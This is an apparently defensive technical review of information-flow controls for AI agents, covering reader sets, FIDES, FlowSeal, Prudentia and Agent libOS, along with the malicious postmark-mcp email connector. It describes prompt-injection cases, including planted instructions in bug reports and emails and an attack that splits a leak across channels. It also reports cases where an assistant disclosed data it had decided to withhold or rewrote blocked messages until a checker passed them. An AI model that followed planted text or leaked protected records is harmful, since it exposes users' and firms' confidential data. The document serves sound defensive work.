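Suppose the office manager asks her assistant to compare a colleague's draft budget with a supplier's quote. The manager, the colleague and the accountant may read the budget. The supplier emailed the quote to the manager and copied in the accountant. The comparison therefore has two readers:

{manager, colleague, accountant} ∩ {manager, accountant, supplier} = {manager, accountant}.

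Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call the rule for sending data "permitted flow". In a call send(R, d), R is the set of recipients and d is the data. The call may run only if every recipient is also a permitted reader:

send(R, d) requires R ⊆ S(d).

| Data | Recipients | Permitted readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Accountant | Manager, accountant | Sends |
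| Comparison | Supplier | Manager, accountant | Refuses |
| Comparison | Accountant and colleague | Manager, accountant | Refuses |
| Note based only on the quote | Supplier | Manager, accountant, supplier | Sends |

No ranking of these people by clearance would give the same results, because the colleague may read the budget but not the quote, and the supplier may read the quote but not the budget. Reader sets also prevent each of the firm's two clients from reading the other's contract, because each contract's set includes only its own client.

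The rule also prevents mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer unread mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have sent the reply.

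Somebody has to rate each recipient in Zhang's registry, whereas reader sets use permissions already stored in the firm's mail and file systems. If those permissions are too broad, the reader sets will be too. For example, if the payroll file is in a folder open to all staff, every employee is a permitted reader. The sets can also be too narrow, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge for email, because people may have shared a message beyond its original recipients.

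### When a trusted request overrides the reader set

The permitted-flow policy does not stop prompt injection. A planted instruction could still make the assistant send the accountant a misleading summary of documents the accountant may read. A second FIDES policy therefore allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to take it.

A firm can require both policies or accept either. Costa and colleagues accepted either for email and chat messages in their tests. If the manager starts a new session and types "send the payroll file to our new pensions adviser", the system sends the message even though the adviser is not in the file's reader set. No outsider's text could have prompted the request, so the system treats the disclosure as intentional. This is called robust declassification, and it spares the manager from approving something she has just asked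 for.

It also gives up some protection against mistakes. If she asks the assistant to send Friday's order to the supplier and the model attaches the payroll file, the context is still trusted, so the message is sent. Requiring both policies would block the message. Of the 27 tools that had a policy in the tests, only the one for adding people to a calendar event required both.

Links need a separate rule because a message sent only to permitted readers can still contain a web address that carries data to an outsider when someone opens it. In the tests, a message containing an untrusted link failed the reader check regardless of who the recipients were.

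### One ceiling for a whole email tool

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in May, as part of the company's Agent Framework, a package of code for building agents. The released version is simpler than the research system. It gives each piece of content two labels:

| Label | Values, from least to most restrictive |
|---|---|
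| Integrity | Trusted, untrusted |
| Confidentiality | Public, private, user identity |

"User identity" covers one user's personal details, credentials and other secrets. When the model reads several items, its context takes the most restrictive of their values on each scale.

A developer then declares what each tool accepts. Setting `accepts_untrusted` to false stops the tool from running once untrusted content has entered the context. The other setting, `max_allowed_confidentiality`, is a ceiling that the framework compares with the label of the whole context, according to Microsoft's documentation. The developer sets this ceiling on the tool, and the documentation describes no setting for a recipient.

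This works well in Microsoft's example, an agent that sorts bug reports on a public GitHub repository. An attacker plants an instruction in one report to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent can read the file, but its context then becomes private. The comment tool has a ceiling of public, so the framework blocks the comment. One ceiling is enough for this tool because anyone can read comments on a public repository, so it has only one audience.

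An email tool's audience depends on the address. Suppose the assistant is about to email the private draft budget, which the accountant may read but the supplier may not.

| Recipient of the budget | Tool ceiling: public | Tool ceiling: private | Reader set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Refuses | Admits | Admits |
| Supplier | Refuses | Admits | Refuses |

Neither tool ceiling is right for both recipients. A developer could split the tool into one that writes only to colleagues and another that writes to anyone, each with its own ceiling. That may be enough for a firm that mainly wants to keep private data inside. But the accountant works outside the firm, and giving every such recipient a separate tool would amount to building an awkward registry.

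Microsoft has also built a prototype that does check recipients. Before an agent posts to a channel in Teams, the company's chat service, the prototype compares the channel's members with the message's permitted readers. If some members are not permitted readers and the context is untrusted, it asks the user whether to proceed and names the people who would gain access. This means more work for developers, who need to supply a labelling function and a policy for each tool on a new service.

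The released version also has a weak default. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework treats a tool's output as untrusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. The documentation describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity, because untrusted content blocks more actions. But an unlabelled payroll file would count as public and pass every ceiling. Developers can set a stricter default for confidentiality, and should do so for an agent that handles a firm's private files. They should also check which version they install, because the May announcement gave the default for integrity as trusted.

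The framework blocks any call that breaks a policy. A developer can instead turn on `approval_on_violation`, which shows the user the tool's name and the label that caused the violation, and lets them override the block. Developers can also apply the labels without enforcing the policies, to see how many calls the framework would block.

For now, a firm may have trouble obtaining the source code. On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, containing code that steals credentials. The public package library no longer offers them, but Microsoft had not reopened the framework's code repository by 25 November. Labels would not stop this kind of theft, because the hostile code runs alongside the check and does not need to make a tool call.

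### Label creep and data the model never reads

With reader sets, label creep means that the list of permitted readers shrinks as the assistant reads more data. If the assistant reads one email from each of three clients, the manager may be the only person allowed to read all three, and the assistant can then write to nobody else. Label creep also affects integrity, since one supplier's email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

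To limit this, when a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the context. If the manager asks the assistant to forward the supplier's latest email to the accountant, the model can write a call that puts `email_1.body` in the message. FIDES inserts the text just before sending and checks it under its own label. The model has not read the email, so its context stays trusted.

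Many tasks depend on what the email says. CaMeL separates planning from reading, but FIDES lets the planning model open a variable, subject to the restrictions that follow from doing so. As in CaMeL, the planning model can also question a quarantined model. The answer goes into another variable, and a developer can limit it to a fixed format, such as a yes or no when the question is whether the supplier wants a meeting. A policy could reasonably allow an answer in a fixed format where it would block free text.

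### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a simple agent that puts all tool results straight into its context. They ran every test five times. The percentages below are averages over the four settings, without attacks.

| System | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no policy checks | 84% | 84% |
| Simple agent, with policy checks | 42% | 44% |
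| FIDES, with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

Hiding data recovered some of the task completion lost to the checks, about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. FIDES still finished far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Some of its failures were by design, such as those on banking tasks in which the user asked the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Others happened because the model confused variable names or opened data it did not need.

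With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks, compared with 73% for the simple agent with checks. Many of those tasks used tools that the policies allowed even in an untrusted context, so hiding data made the tasks harder with little benefit.

The researchers also ran AgentDojo's strongest standard attack against GPT-4o. After removing cases the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful injections against the simple agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either system. The protection therefore came from the checks, and the variables reduced how much the checks interfered with the agent's tasks.

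These results give little evidence of how many tasks an agent would fail because of reader sets. The tested version hid untrusted data but not data that was merely confidential, and only six of the 27 tools had a policy that checked readers. An assistant that handles many clients' private papers could fail more tasks because of shrinking reader sets than this benchmark suggests.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce label creep by estimating which earlier material the model needs. Before each step, a screening program marks the relevant parts of the conversation. The system combines their labels and hides anything with a label more restrictive than the combined one. If the screener wrongly leaves out the payroll file, the model can't read it, so this may spoil the task but should not leak the file. One version of the screener is a second language model, and the other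 uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of a model's input affected its output.

RTBAS asks the user to confirm a call only when the call would break a policy. In the AgentDojo test, which left users out, RTBAS refused such calls. Across 629 attack trials with GPT-4o, it prevented every attack that violated its policies. In one further case, the planted text was in material labelled as the user's own, so the policies did not apply to it. Without attacks, the two screeners reduced task completion by 10% and 7.4%. These losses are not directly comparable with the much larger ones reported for FIDES, because the two teams labelled the benchmark's data differently.

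On banking tasks, the version of the screening with a second language model also raised the average running time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and roughly doubled the price.

Zhong's team also wrote 37 tasks to test privacy, covering payments, flight booking and shopping. A system that asked the user to confirm every call did so needlessly in 11 of them. RTBAS asked needlessly in three with the language-model screener and six with the attention screener. Each version also failed to ask in four cases where the researchers thought it should have. With the language-model screener, the agent completed 40% of the tasks if the user refused every request and 83% if the user allowed every one.

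### Approval by habit

Many agents ask for approval before any action with consequences. Zhong and colleagues warn that constant requests lead people to approve them without thinking or to abandon the system. Microsoft likewise writes that human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance".

The usual reply is that the manager would pay more attention to a few requests that needed her judgement. Kolluri and colleagues designed an agent called Prudentia to reduce the number of requests. It uses the same checks as FIDES, but its model is given each tool's policy and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, it is meant to write down why it needs the contents and which tools it will call next. It can then look for a plan that breaks no policy, whereas with FIDES the problem might show up only when a call fails.

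Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted. Suppose a colleague's email lists ten tasks for the assistant. The user may have to approve ten separate actions if the model opens the email as untrusted text, but only needs to give one approval if they endorse the email first.

The researchers counted the approvals each system needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. The table gives the average total per benchmark run.

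| Model | Approval for every consequential action | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 80% of the tasks, about the same as FIDES, with less than a fifth of the approvals. It completed 73% of all tasks without any approvals, compared with 57% for FIDES. But with GPT-4o, Prudentia requested approval three times as often as FIDES and completed only slightly more tasks (61% against 56%). Planning around policies seems to require a model that reasons well.

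Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, the average task cost 4 to 6 US cents, roughly four to ten times as much as the simple agent with checks. For office work, that is probably less than the cost of the manager's time.

A second test ran Prudentia on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack in 84 cases per model. The tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to open untrusted text to decide what to do.

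None of these experiments measured how real people respond. Kolluri's team assumed that users would approve harmless actions and stop malicious ones, which the objection disputes. Their evidence that interruptions wear people down comes from earlier research on security warnings and medical software alerts. The new results show that an agent can ask less often, but it is still untested whether people then make better decisions.

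Fewer approval requests may help the manager catch a malicious one. Suppose one malicious request reaches her during a run through the 97 tasks with GPT-5. It would be one of about 53 requests if she had to approve every consequential action, but one of about eight with Prudentia, so she could spend longer on each. A prompt that names the people who would newly gain access, as the Teams prototype's does, should also be easier to judge than one that gives only a tool and a label.

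But an endorsement permits much more than an ordinary approval. If the colleague's email contains a planted eleventh job and the manager endorses the email without reading to the end, the planted text becomes trusted. Prudentia allows a message if either its context is trusted or its recipients may read the data, so the agent could then follow the planted job and send the payroll file to anyone. Kolluri's team decided against letting users lift secrecy restrictions in bulk, because whether to lift them depends on the situation. A careless endorsement can have the same effect as lifting them in bulk.

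A release in Agent libOS, by contrast, covers one transfer of one piece of data to one sink. A firm could combine the two approaches by letting an endorsement authorise the ten jobs while still requiring every recipient of sensitive data to be a permitted reader. The manager would see a few more requests, each for approval to send a particular file to a particular person.

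## FlowSeal: what to do about recipients on no list

Reader sets and registries both require someone to decide in advance who may receive what. The office manager's assistant also gets mail from people nobody has considered, such as a new customer, a job applicant or a colleague's landlord. An allowlist stops the assistant from answering any of them, while the default in Zhang's Agent libOS lets them all receive data labelled "normal". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FlowSeal that examines the message itself. A second language model compares the text with the records the firm wants to protect, and the message goes out only if it reveals nothing from them.

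The attacker in this work is the recipient, who tries to persuade the assistant to disclose information by using ordinary conversation. Shim's team leave prompt injection to other defences.

### Trusted, untrusted and unknown recipients

FlowSeal puts every recipient in one of three classes. The trusted class starts with only the person whose data the assistant holds, and that person can add others. The untrusted class contains recipients that somebody has explicitly barred, such as a known phishing account. Everyone else is unknown. Messages to trusted recipients go out unchecked, and messages to untrusted recipients never go out. Whether a message to an unknown recipient goes out depends on its content.

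An allowlist treats the phishing account and the landlord alike, even though the firm has evidence against the phishing account and none about the landlord, who may have a good reason to write.

Before the assistant starts work, the firm registers its sensitive records. Each entry holds the record's text, its category, its owner and the people who may receive it. Staff can enter these details by hand, or a program can take them from contact lists and file permissions.

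An interceptor, which is ordinary code between the model and its tools, handles every tool call. When the assistant reads a file or an email, the interceptor scans the result for registered records and adds any it finds to a list of records read. If the assistant writes a summary that draws on two records, the recipient needs authorisation for both. FlowSeal starts with every registered record on the list, so a record counts even if the scan misses it. The drawback is that nearly every message to an unknown recipient needs a content check.

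### A landlord asks about a salary

Suppose a colleague, Tom, wants to rent a flat, and the landlord emails the firm to ask what he earns. The firm has registered two of Tom's records: his salary and a note about sick leave. The landlord's address is in neither the trusted nor the untrusted class.

The assistant reads the email, looks up Tom's pay and drafts a reply with the figure. When it tries to send the reply, the interceptor takes the address and text from the tool call. The interceptor finds that the landlord is unknown and collects the records the landlord is not authorised to receive, namely both of Tom's records.

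The interceptor passes only those records and the draft to the checker, a separate call to a language model. The checker doesn't receive the landlord's email, so it makes no difference how urgent or official the request sounded. It returns one word, "safe" or "blocked". Here it returns "blocked", because the draft contains Tom's salary.

The interceptor sends the assistant a notice of the block, with a recommendation to request access. The assistant can then submit a request that names the record, the landlord, the purpose and the channel, and FlowSeal passes it to Tom for approval. If Tom approves, FlowSeal returns the approved content for the assistant to send and moves the landlord to the trusted class. If he refuses, the assistant can still reply that the firm has received the enquiry. The checker compares that reply with Tom's records and allows it because it contains nothing from them.

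Under the plain flow rule, label creep would block even the harmless reply, because the assistant has read a salary. The checker, a language model, avoids this by deciding that a particular text reveals nothing sensitive. This is declassification, which Agent libOS never allows a language model to do.

### What Tom's consent permits

FlowSeal's formal model has three labels. Outside recipients start with the lowest, the assistant's working memory has the middle one, and protected records have the highest. Write ℓ(c) for the label of a text c and ℓ(d) for the label of a destination d. The text may go to the destination if

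ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE,

where ⊑ means "is no higher than" and declassify is the checker. The label ℓ(d) does the job of a sensitivity ceiling, and consent raises it to the highest level. A trusted recipient therefore has no ceiling in practice, because no record is too sensitive for it.

Shim's team define the promotion as applying "for those records" that the owner agreed to share. But they also define trusted recipients as people the assistant may always write to, and their published algorithm follows that second definition. It first checks whether the destination is trusted and, if so, sends the message without looking up which records the consent covered.

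| Later message to the landlord | If consent covers only the named record | Algorithm as published |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's salary again | Sends | Sends |
| Tom's sick-leave note | Blocks | Sends |
| Another employee's salary | Blocks | Sends |

The last row arises because the model assumes a single data owner, but a firm has many. The algorithm also has no step for withdrawing trust. The experiments would not have exposed any of this, because the owners never gave consent in the leakage tests.

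FlowSeal could fix this with a small change, by leaving the landlord in the unknown class and adding the landlord's address to the list of those who may receive Tom's salary record. The interceptor already leaves out authorised records when it calls the checker, so the salary record could be sent while the checker still looked for the sick-leave note.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that stores consent in this narrower way, with each answer covering one data item and one recipient. If a user lets an airline have their date of birth, GAAP prompts them again before the airline can receive a confirmation number. The user can also approve a transfer just once, or withdraw a permission later.

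GAAP has no checker, so it asks the user about every new pair. Over 20 tasks it interrupted the user 39 times, or 58 times when the researchers erased its stored answers between tasks. It completed 76% of the tasks, compared with 81% for an unprotected agent. A firm whose staff already approve prompts by habit may find about two interruptions per task too many, though the number should fall as GAAP stores more answers.

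Trust in a recipient can also be limited to data below a certain level of sensitivity. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, treats any destination the firm has not listed as a possible route for data theft, according to Anthropic's documentation. Listing a destination does not clear it for all data. A private code repository may receive confidential material, but being private is not enough to let it receive secrets or personal data. A similar limit on Tom's landlord would allow the agent to send his salary but not his sick-leave note.

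### A guarantee with one exception

The confidentiality theorem covers any sequence of actions the assistant might take. It guarantees that FlowSeal never sends text derived from a protected record to a destination with the lowest label, unless the checker wrongly returns "safe".

The proof is short. Every outgoing message passes through the interceptor. Anything the assistant derives from a protected record has at least the middle label, which is higher than the destination's, so the first half of the rule fails and a message containing it can leave only if the checker approves. The remaining risk is therefore in the checker, but the theorem doesn't measure how large that risk is.

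This is still worth having, because a clever request can no longer prevent the check from running. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes PrivacyChecker, a defence in which the assistant's own model lists each flow of information and judges whether it is appropriate. With the model DeepSeek-R1, 36 leaks remained, and the researchers read them all. In 11, the model had correctly decided to withhold the information but then disclosed it anyway. An interceptor that enforced the decision would have stopped those. In 18 others, the model made the wrong decision. FlowSeal's checker could do the same, although its task of comparing two texts is easier.

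The proof also assumes that every outgoing message passes through the interceptor and that the firm has registered its records. The algorithm runs any tool not on its lists without a check, so if a developer adds a messaging tool and forgets to classify it, that tool can send messages unchecked. In one of the published failures, the assistant disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered, so the checker had nothing to compare it with. Agent libOS has the same weakness when a payroll file is mislabelled.

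The checker isn't fully cut off from the attacker either. If the assistant's draft quotes the landlord's email, the checker reads the landlord's words too. An attacker who knew this might try to write something that influenced the verdict, a kind of attack that Shim's team set aside.

It is hard to say how often such a checker errs, but models that grade leakage tests do a similar job. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a judging model missed about 7% of leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless passages. The judge in *AgentCIScope* (2026) agreed with human annotators on 92% of 50 tasks. Making a checker block fewer harmless actions can also make it let more harmful ones through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a second stage of review cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the share of simulated data thefts that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

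These errors are more serious because FlowSeal's assistant can rewrite a blocked message and try again. In one published trace, the checker approved a vague rewrite when the assistant submitted it for review, then blocked it when the assistant tried to send it. The block prevented a leak, but the trace shows that the checker can give different answers about much the same text. If the checker wrongly passed 5% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten got through. A firm can limit the number of tries. Auto mode, for example, stops the model and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

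### Leakage under three new attacks

Shim's team ran their main tests on a simulation from *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025). Each scenario has three agents: one represents the data's owner, one is the assistant that holds the data, and one tries to obtain it. They communicate through imitation versions of services such as Gmail and the shared workspace Notion. Zhang and Yang had language models alternate between searching for better attacks and better defences. The defences are instructions in the assistant's prompt. The second, D2, is a strict procedure in which the assistant must check who is asking, request the owner's consent and wait for a direct reply.

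The procedure begins only when the assistant recognises a request for information, so Shim's team designed three attacks that do not look like requests. The first presents the disclosure as joint work on a shared document. The second relies on what the assistant's edits reveal, and the third splits the exchange between two channels. The team ran each of 105 scenarios three times, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the assistant's model and DeepSeek-R1 judging what had leaked.

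The table gives the percentage of sensitive items that leaked under each attack. Its last row gives the percentage of harmless tasks that the assistant completed when nobody was attacking.

| Test | D1, a simpler prompt | D2 | D3, a later version | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work | 31.8% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| Revealing edits | 54.7% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 39.7% | 2.2% |
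| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 60.7% | 72.4% |

The drop from 52.2% to 0.5% is relative to an assistant that already had a careful prompt, not an undefended one. D2 was also a weak baseline, since the simpler D1 leaked less under all three attacks. But FlowSeal also leaked far less than D1 and completed nearly as many harmless tasks. Its leakage under the joint-work attack stayed below 2% when the researchers ran the assistant on either of two other models. A run with FlowSeal cost about 2 US cents more than one without a defence and took 37% longer.

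The team also converted scenarios from two other benchmarks into the same simulation. FlowSeal leaked 0.5% of the items in PrivacyLens and 3.3% in ConVerse.

A small live test covered only the attack based on edits. It used real Gmail and Notion accounts that the researchers had created for the study and filled with data about fictional people. With Wang and colleagues' PrivacyChecker, whose verdicts the assistant was free to ignore, 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked, compared with none under FlowSeal. However, a leak counted only if the exact wording of a sensitive fact appeared in Notion, so the test missed paraphrases. It also missed facts that the assistant revealed through its edits without writing them down, which is how the attack was meant to work.

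A more serious limit is that nobody has yet designed an attack against FlowSeal's checker. The three new attacks exploit prompts that depend on the assistant noticing a request, and FlowSeal removes that dependence. Zhang and Yang's results show how much a defence can weaken once attackers adapt to it. They scored each defence by how much leaked and how soon. D1 held the score to 2.5% against the attacks it was built to stop, but the score rose to 42.2% after one more round of searching for attacks. Shim's team suggest that spreading a fact over several messages that each look harmless might work against FlowSeal.

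FlowSeal does not test CaMeL or FIDES on these scenarios either. A reader-set check would probably have blocked most of the same leaks, because the person asking was not a permitted reader, however they framed the request. It would also have blocked many harmless replies, since the assistant had read the protected records. The comparison would show how many more harmless replies the checker allows than a fixed rule does, and how many more leaks it lets through.

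### Blocking every stranger, or none

The researchers also tested two versions of FlowSeal that replaced the checker with a fixed answer. One blocked every message to an unknown recipient, and the other allowed them all. The leakage figures are for the joint-work attack.

| Treatment of unknown recipients | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the content | 0.5% | 72.4% |
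| Block every message | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Admit every message | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Checking the content lowered task completion by 7 percentage points compared with admitting every recipient, and it prevented nearly all the leaks. Most of FlowSeal's protection therefore comes from the checker. Leakage was 28.4% with the interceptor switched off, only slightly worse than with an interceptor that admitted every recipient.

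Oddly, blocking everything leaked more than checking, but the difference is about three runs out of 315 and may be chance. Blocking should have stopped every message to an unknown recipient, so the remaining leaks came from somewhere else, perhaps a tool that the interceptor did not cover or a mistake by the judging model. Either way, differences of a percentage point in these tests mean little.

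The system that blocked unknown recipients completed no tasks because every recipient in the simulation was unknown and the data's owners ignored every request for consent. The result is therefore not decisive evidence against strict defaults. The office manager writes mostly to a few dozen people whom the firm could list. If one task in ten involved somebody new, blocking unknown recipients would stop about a tenth of her tasks.

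Whether that is acceptable depends on the work. The firm knows everyone who needs payroll data, so a payroll assistant can refuse all other recipients and lose little. An assistant that answers enquiries from the public has to write to strangers, so a strict default would make it useless. The firm could run the two as separate agents and give only the first access to the payroll file. A content checker is most useful when one assistant has to do both jobs, but its mistakes could also do the most harm there.

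### When the owner would have agreed

The harmless tasks were only requests for things like general advice, so the 72.4% does not show whether FlowSeal lets people share protected data when they should. To test that separately, the researchers rewrote the attacks as legitimate requests and instructed the data's owner to consent if asked, which made disclosure the right outcome.

| Defence | Authorised items disclosed | Consent requests per run |
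|---|---|---|
| D1 | 63.2% | 0.98 |
| D2 | 66.6% | 1.01 |
| D3 | 61.0% | 0.92 |
| FAN-LCF, a model that filters outgoing messages | 85.6% | 0.95 |
| FlowSeal | 32.7% | 0.71 |

FlowSeal delivered about a third of what the owners were willing to share, while the other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. Shim's team attribute the gap to FlowSeal's assistant asking for consent less often. That can be only part of the reason, because dividing the disclosure rate by the number of requests per run gives about 46% for FlowSeal and at least 64% for every other defence. Some of the failures must therefore have come after the assistant had asked.

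For Tom, this could mean losing the flat because the assistant sent the landlord a polite reply without his salary and never told him about the enquiry. The assistant decides whether to request consent, and it can easily finish the task with a vague answer that passes the checker. The interceptor could instead ask Tom for consent itself whenever the checker blocks a message. Tom would then hear about the landlord even if the assistant gave up, but he would also hear about every stranger who persuaded the assistant to draft something about him. A daily limit on the consent requests each unknown sender can trigger would keep that manageable.

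## An email tool's hidden copy: declaring every recipient of an operation

FlowSeal, CaMeL, FIDES and Agent libOS check recipients in different ways, but they all need a list of who the recipients are. For an email, the tool call may not name all of them. In September 2025, a connector that let AI agents send email started adding an extra recipient after the agent had made the call.

### The blind copy in postmark-mcp

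Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' software, had published the code for an experimental MCP connector on GitHub so that AI assistants could send mail through its service. Someone unconnected with the company copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied every message to an outside address.

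The security company Koi found the line after its scanning software flagged the new version. The 15 earlier versions had worked as advertised. By The Hacker News's dates, the tool became malicious after two days, though Koi also warns of tools that people come to trust over months before they become malicious.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, at 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That would mean 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Only the downloads were counted, and they can include repeat installations and automated scans.

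Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the change. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed a day later. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which prevented new installations but left existing ones running. Postmark said it was not involved with the package and had never published its connector on npm, and that its service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

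An assistant using this connector would have named one recipient and received confirmation that the message was sent, but the connector gave Postmark a message with two recipients. Postmark's servers delivered both copies, so an allowlist of web addresses would have applied only to the connection to Postmark, which any firm using the connector had to approve.

### Every recipient has to pass

In Agent libOS, Zhang requires an operation to declare a sink for every actual recipient, and clearing only the main one is not enough. Write D(o) for the sinks that operation o declares, and A(o) for the recipients that actually obtain the data. The runtime can check only the declared ones:

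L(x) ≤ min c(s), taken over every s in D(o).

This protects the data only if the declaration is complete, meaning A(o) ⊆ D(o). Suppose the office manager's assistant sends the supplier a reply at level 1 through the malicious connector. The declared set contains only the supplier, whose ceiling is 1, so the runtime allows the reply. A complete declaration would also have included the stranger's mailbox. If the firm gives strangers a ceiling of 0, the limit becomes min(1, 0) = 0 and the runtime blocks the reply. Under Agent libOS's looser default for unlisted sinks, the reply would have gone out even with a complete declaration.

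The rule also matters when nobody is being dishonest. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to email a level 2 draft budget to the accountant and copy the firm's finance mailing list. The email tool also sends the text of each message to an outside logging service, which helps the firm's technicians trace faults. The accountant has a ceiling of 3, the mailing list has 2 and the logging service has 1.

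| Sinks declared | Lowest ceiling | Draft budget (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 3 | Admits |
| Accountant and mailing list | min(3, 2) = 2 | Admits |
| Accountant, mailing list and logging service | min(3, 2, 1) = 1 | Refuses |

The refusal could reasonably annoy the manager, who never asked to send the budget to a logging service. Raising the service's ceiling to 2 would let the message through, but it would also let the service keep every confidential email the assistant sends. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists logs among the places where attackers later collect sensitive data.

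A better fix is to send the service less. If it receives only the time, size and delivery status of each message, the firm can label that record 1. The general rule compares each recipient's ceiling with what that recipient gets. Write x_s for the data that reaches s:

L(x_s) ≤ c(s) for every s in A(o).

The budget can now go to the accountant and the list because 2 ≤ min(3, 2), and the log record can go to the service because 1 ≤ 1. Postmark's official connector takes a similar approach. By default, it masks all but the first and last characters of email addresses in its logs.

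### Recipients that the tool call leaves out

The finance list's ceiling of 2 assumes that its members are all staff. If a consultant with a ceiling of 1 has joined, the list's real ceiling is 1, and the budget should not go there. The runtime can look up the members before sending each message, but the mail server usually expands the list later, when somebody new may have joined. The runtime can avoid this problem by sending to the individual addresses it has checked. The only safe ceiling for a list that anyone can join is 0.

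A tool call that adds a guest to a calendar event may contain only an address, but the guest receives everything already in the event, such as notes, attachments and the names of other guests. The runtime therefore has to use the label of the whole event as L(x). Similarly, when a call gives somebody access to a shared folder, the runtime has to use the label of the whole folder. Because calendar invitations can disclose an event's existing contents, requiring them to satisfy both FIDES policies seems right.

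A link can reach an extra recipient before anyone clicks it. When the assistant posts a link in a chat, the chat service may fetch the page to show its title and picture, which gives the site's operator the full web address. Many assistants also fetch previews of pages mentioned in a conversation, even if the user hasn't asked about them. The model makes no tool call for these previews, so a runtime that checks only tool calls will miss the request. The runtime should treat the preview as a separate operation, with the site as the sink.

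A webhook is a web address that a service contacts whenever a certain event occurs, such as a delivered or bounced email. Once an agent has set one up, whoever owns the address keeps receiving data from later operations, even though the tool calls for those operations never mention it. Postmark's connector can create webhooks. A firm can restrict them to its own domains, but it has to turn that restriction on.

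A firm that adds a second model as a safety check can easily forget to declare that model's provider as a recipient. If an outside provider runs FlowSeal's checker, that provider receives the protected records along with the draft, even when the checker blocks the message.

People who approve an agent's actions are recipients too. Agent libOS applies its flow rules to data shown to a person. If the office manager is on holiday and her approval requests go to a temporary colleague, a request that displays the payroll summary discloses it to the colleague even if they refuse the request. The runtime should choose an approver whose ceiling covers the data, or show only a description of it.

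### Different sinks for fetch, push and pull request

Agent libOS's Git operations show how a tool can declare its recipients properly. Some Git options and repository settings can run other programs or change where data goes. A model that could write any Git command could therefore choose a destination indirectly, even if a wrapper blocked the obvious ways to do so.

Zhang gives the model a fixed set of operations instead. Each works on one repository that the host has chosen. The model can select only a remote that the repository already lists. Every operation declares whether it brings data in, sends it out or both, and which sinks have to pass.

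| Operation | Sinks that have to pass |
|---|---|
| Reading the history or comparing versions | None, since data only comes in |
| Changing the local repository | The local repository |
| Fetch | The local repository |
| Push | The exact remote that receives the changes |
| Creating or merging a pull request | The pull request and the repository |

Fetch has an entry, even though it looks like a download, because it copies data from the remote into a repository that other people may be able to read. If the firm fetches a client's private code into a repository shared with contractors, the contractors become recipients. A pull request, which proposes a change for others to review, has two sinks because the people who can see the proposal may differ from those who can read the repository.

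The declaration also depends on the repository's state. Before changing anything, the runtime compares the repository's files, settings and branches with a fingerprint from an earlier read. If somebody has altered a setting since then, the operation does not start. The runtime also disables hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically at certain steps, and refuses to proceed if the settings call for an outside helper or a proxy. Any of these could send data to an undeclared recipient.

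This precision takes a lot of work for one tool, and it has gaps. The pull requests are simulated inside the local repository. On a real hosting service, a new pull request may email everyone following the project and start automated tests on other companies' machines. If the agent has separate permission to run ordinary programs, one of those programs can call Git directly and bypass the declarations.

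### Leaks that the final answer does not show

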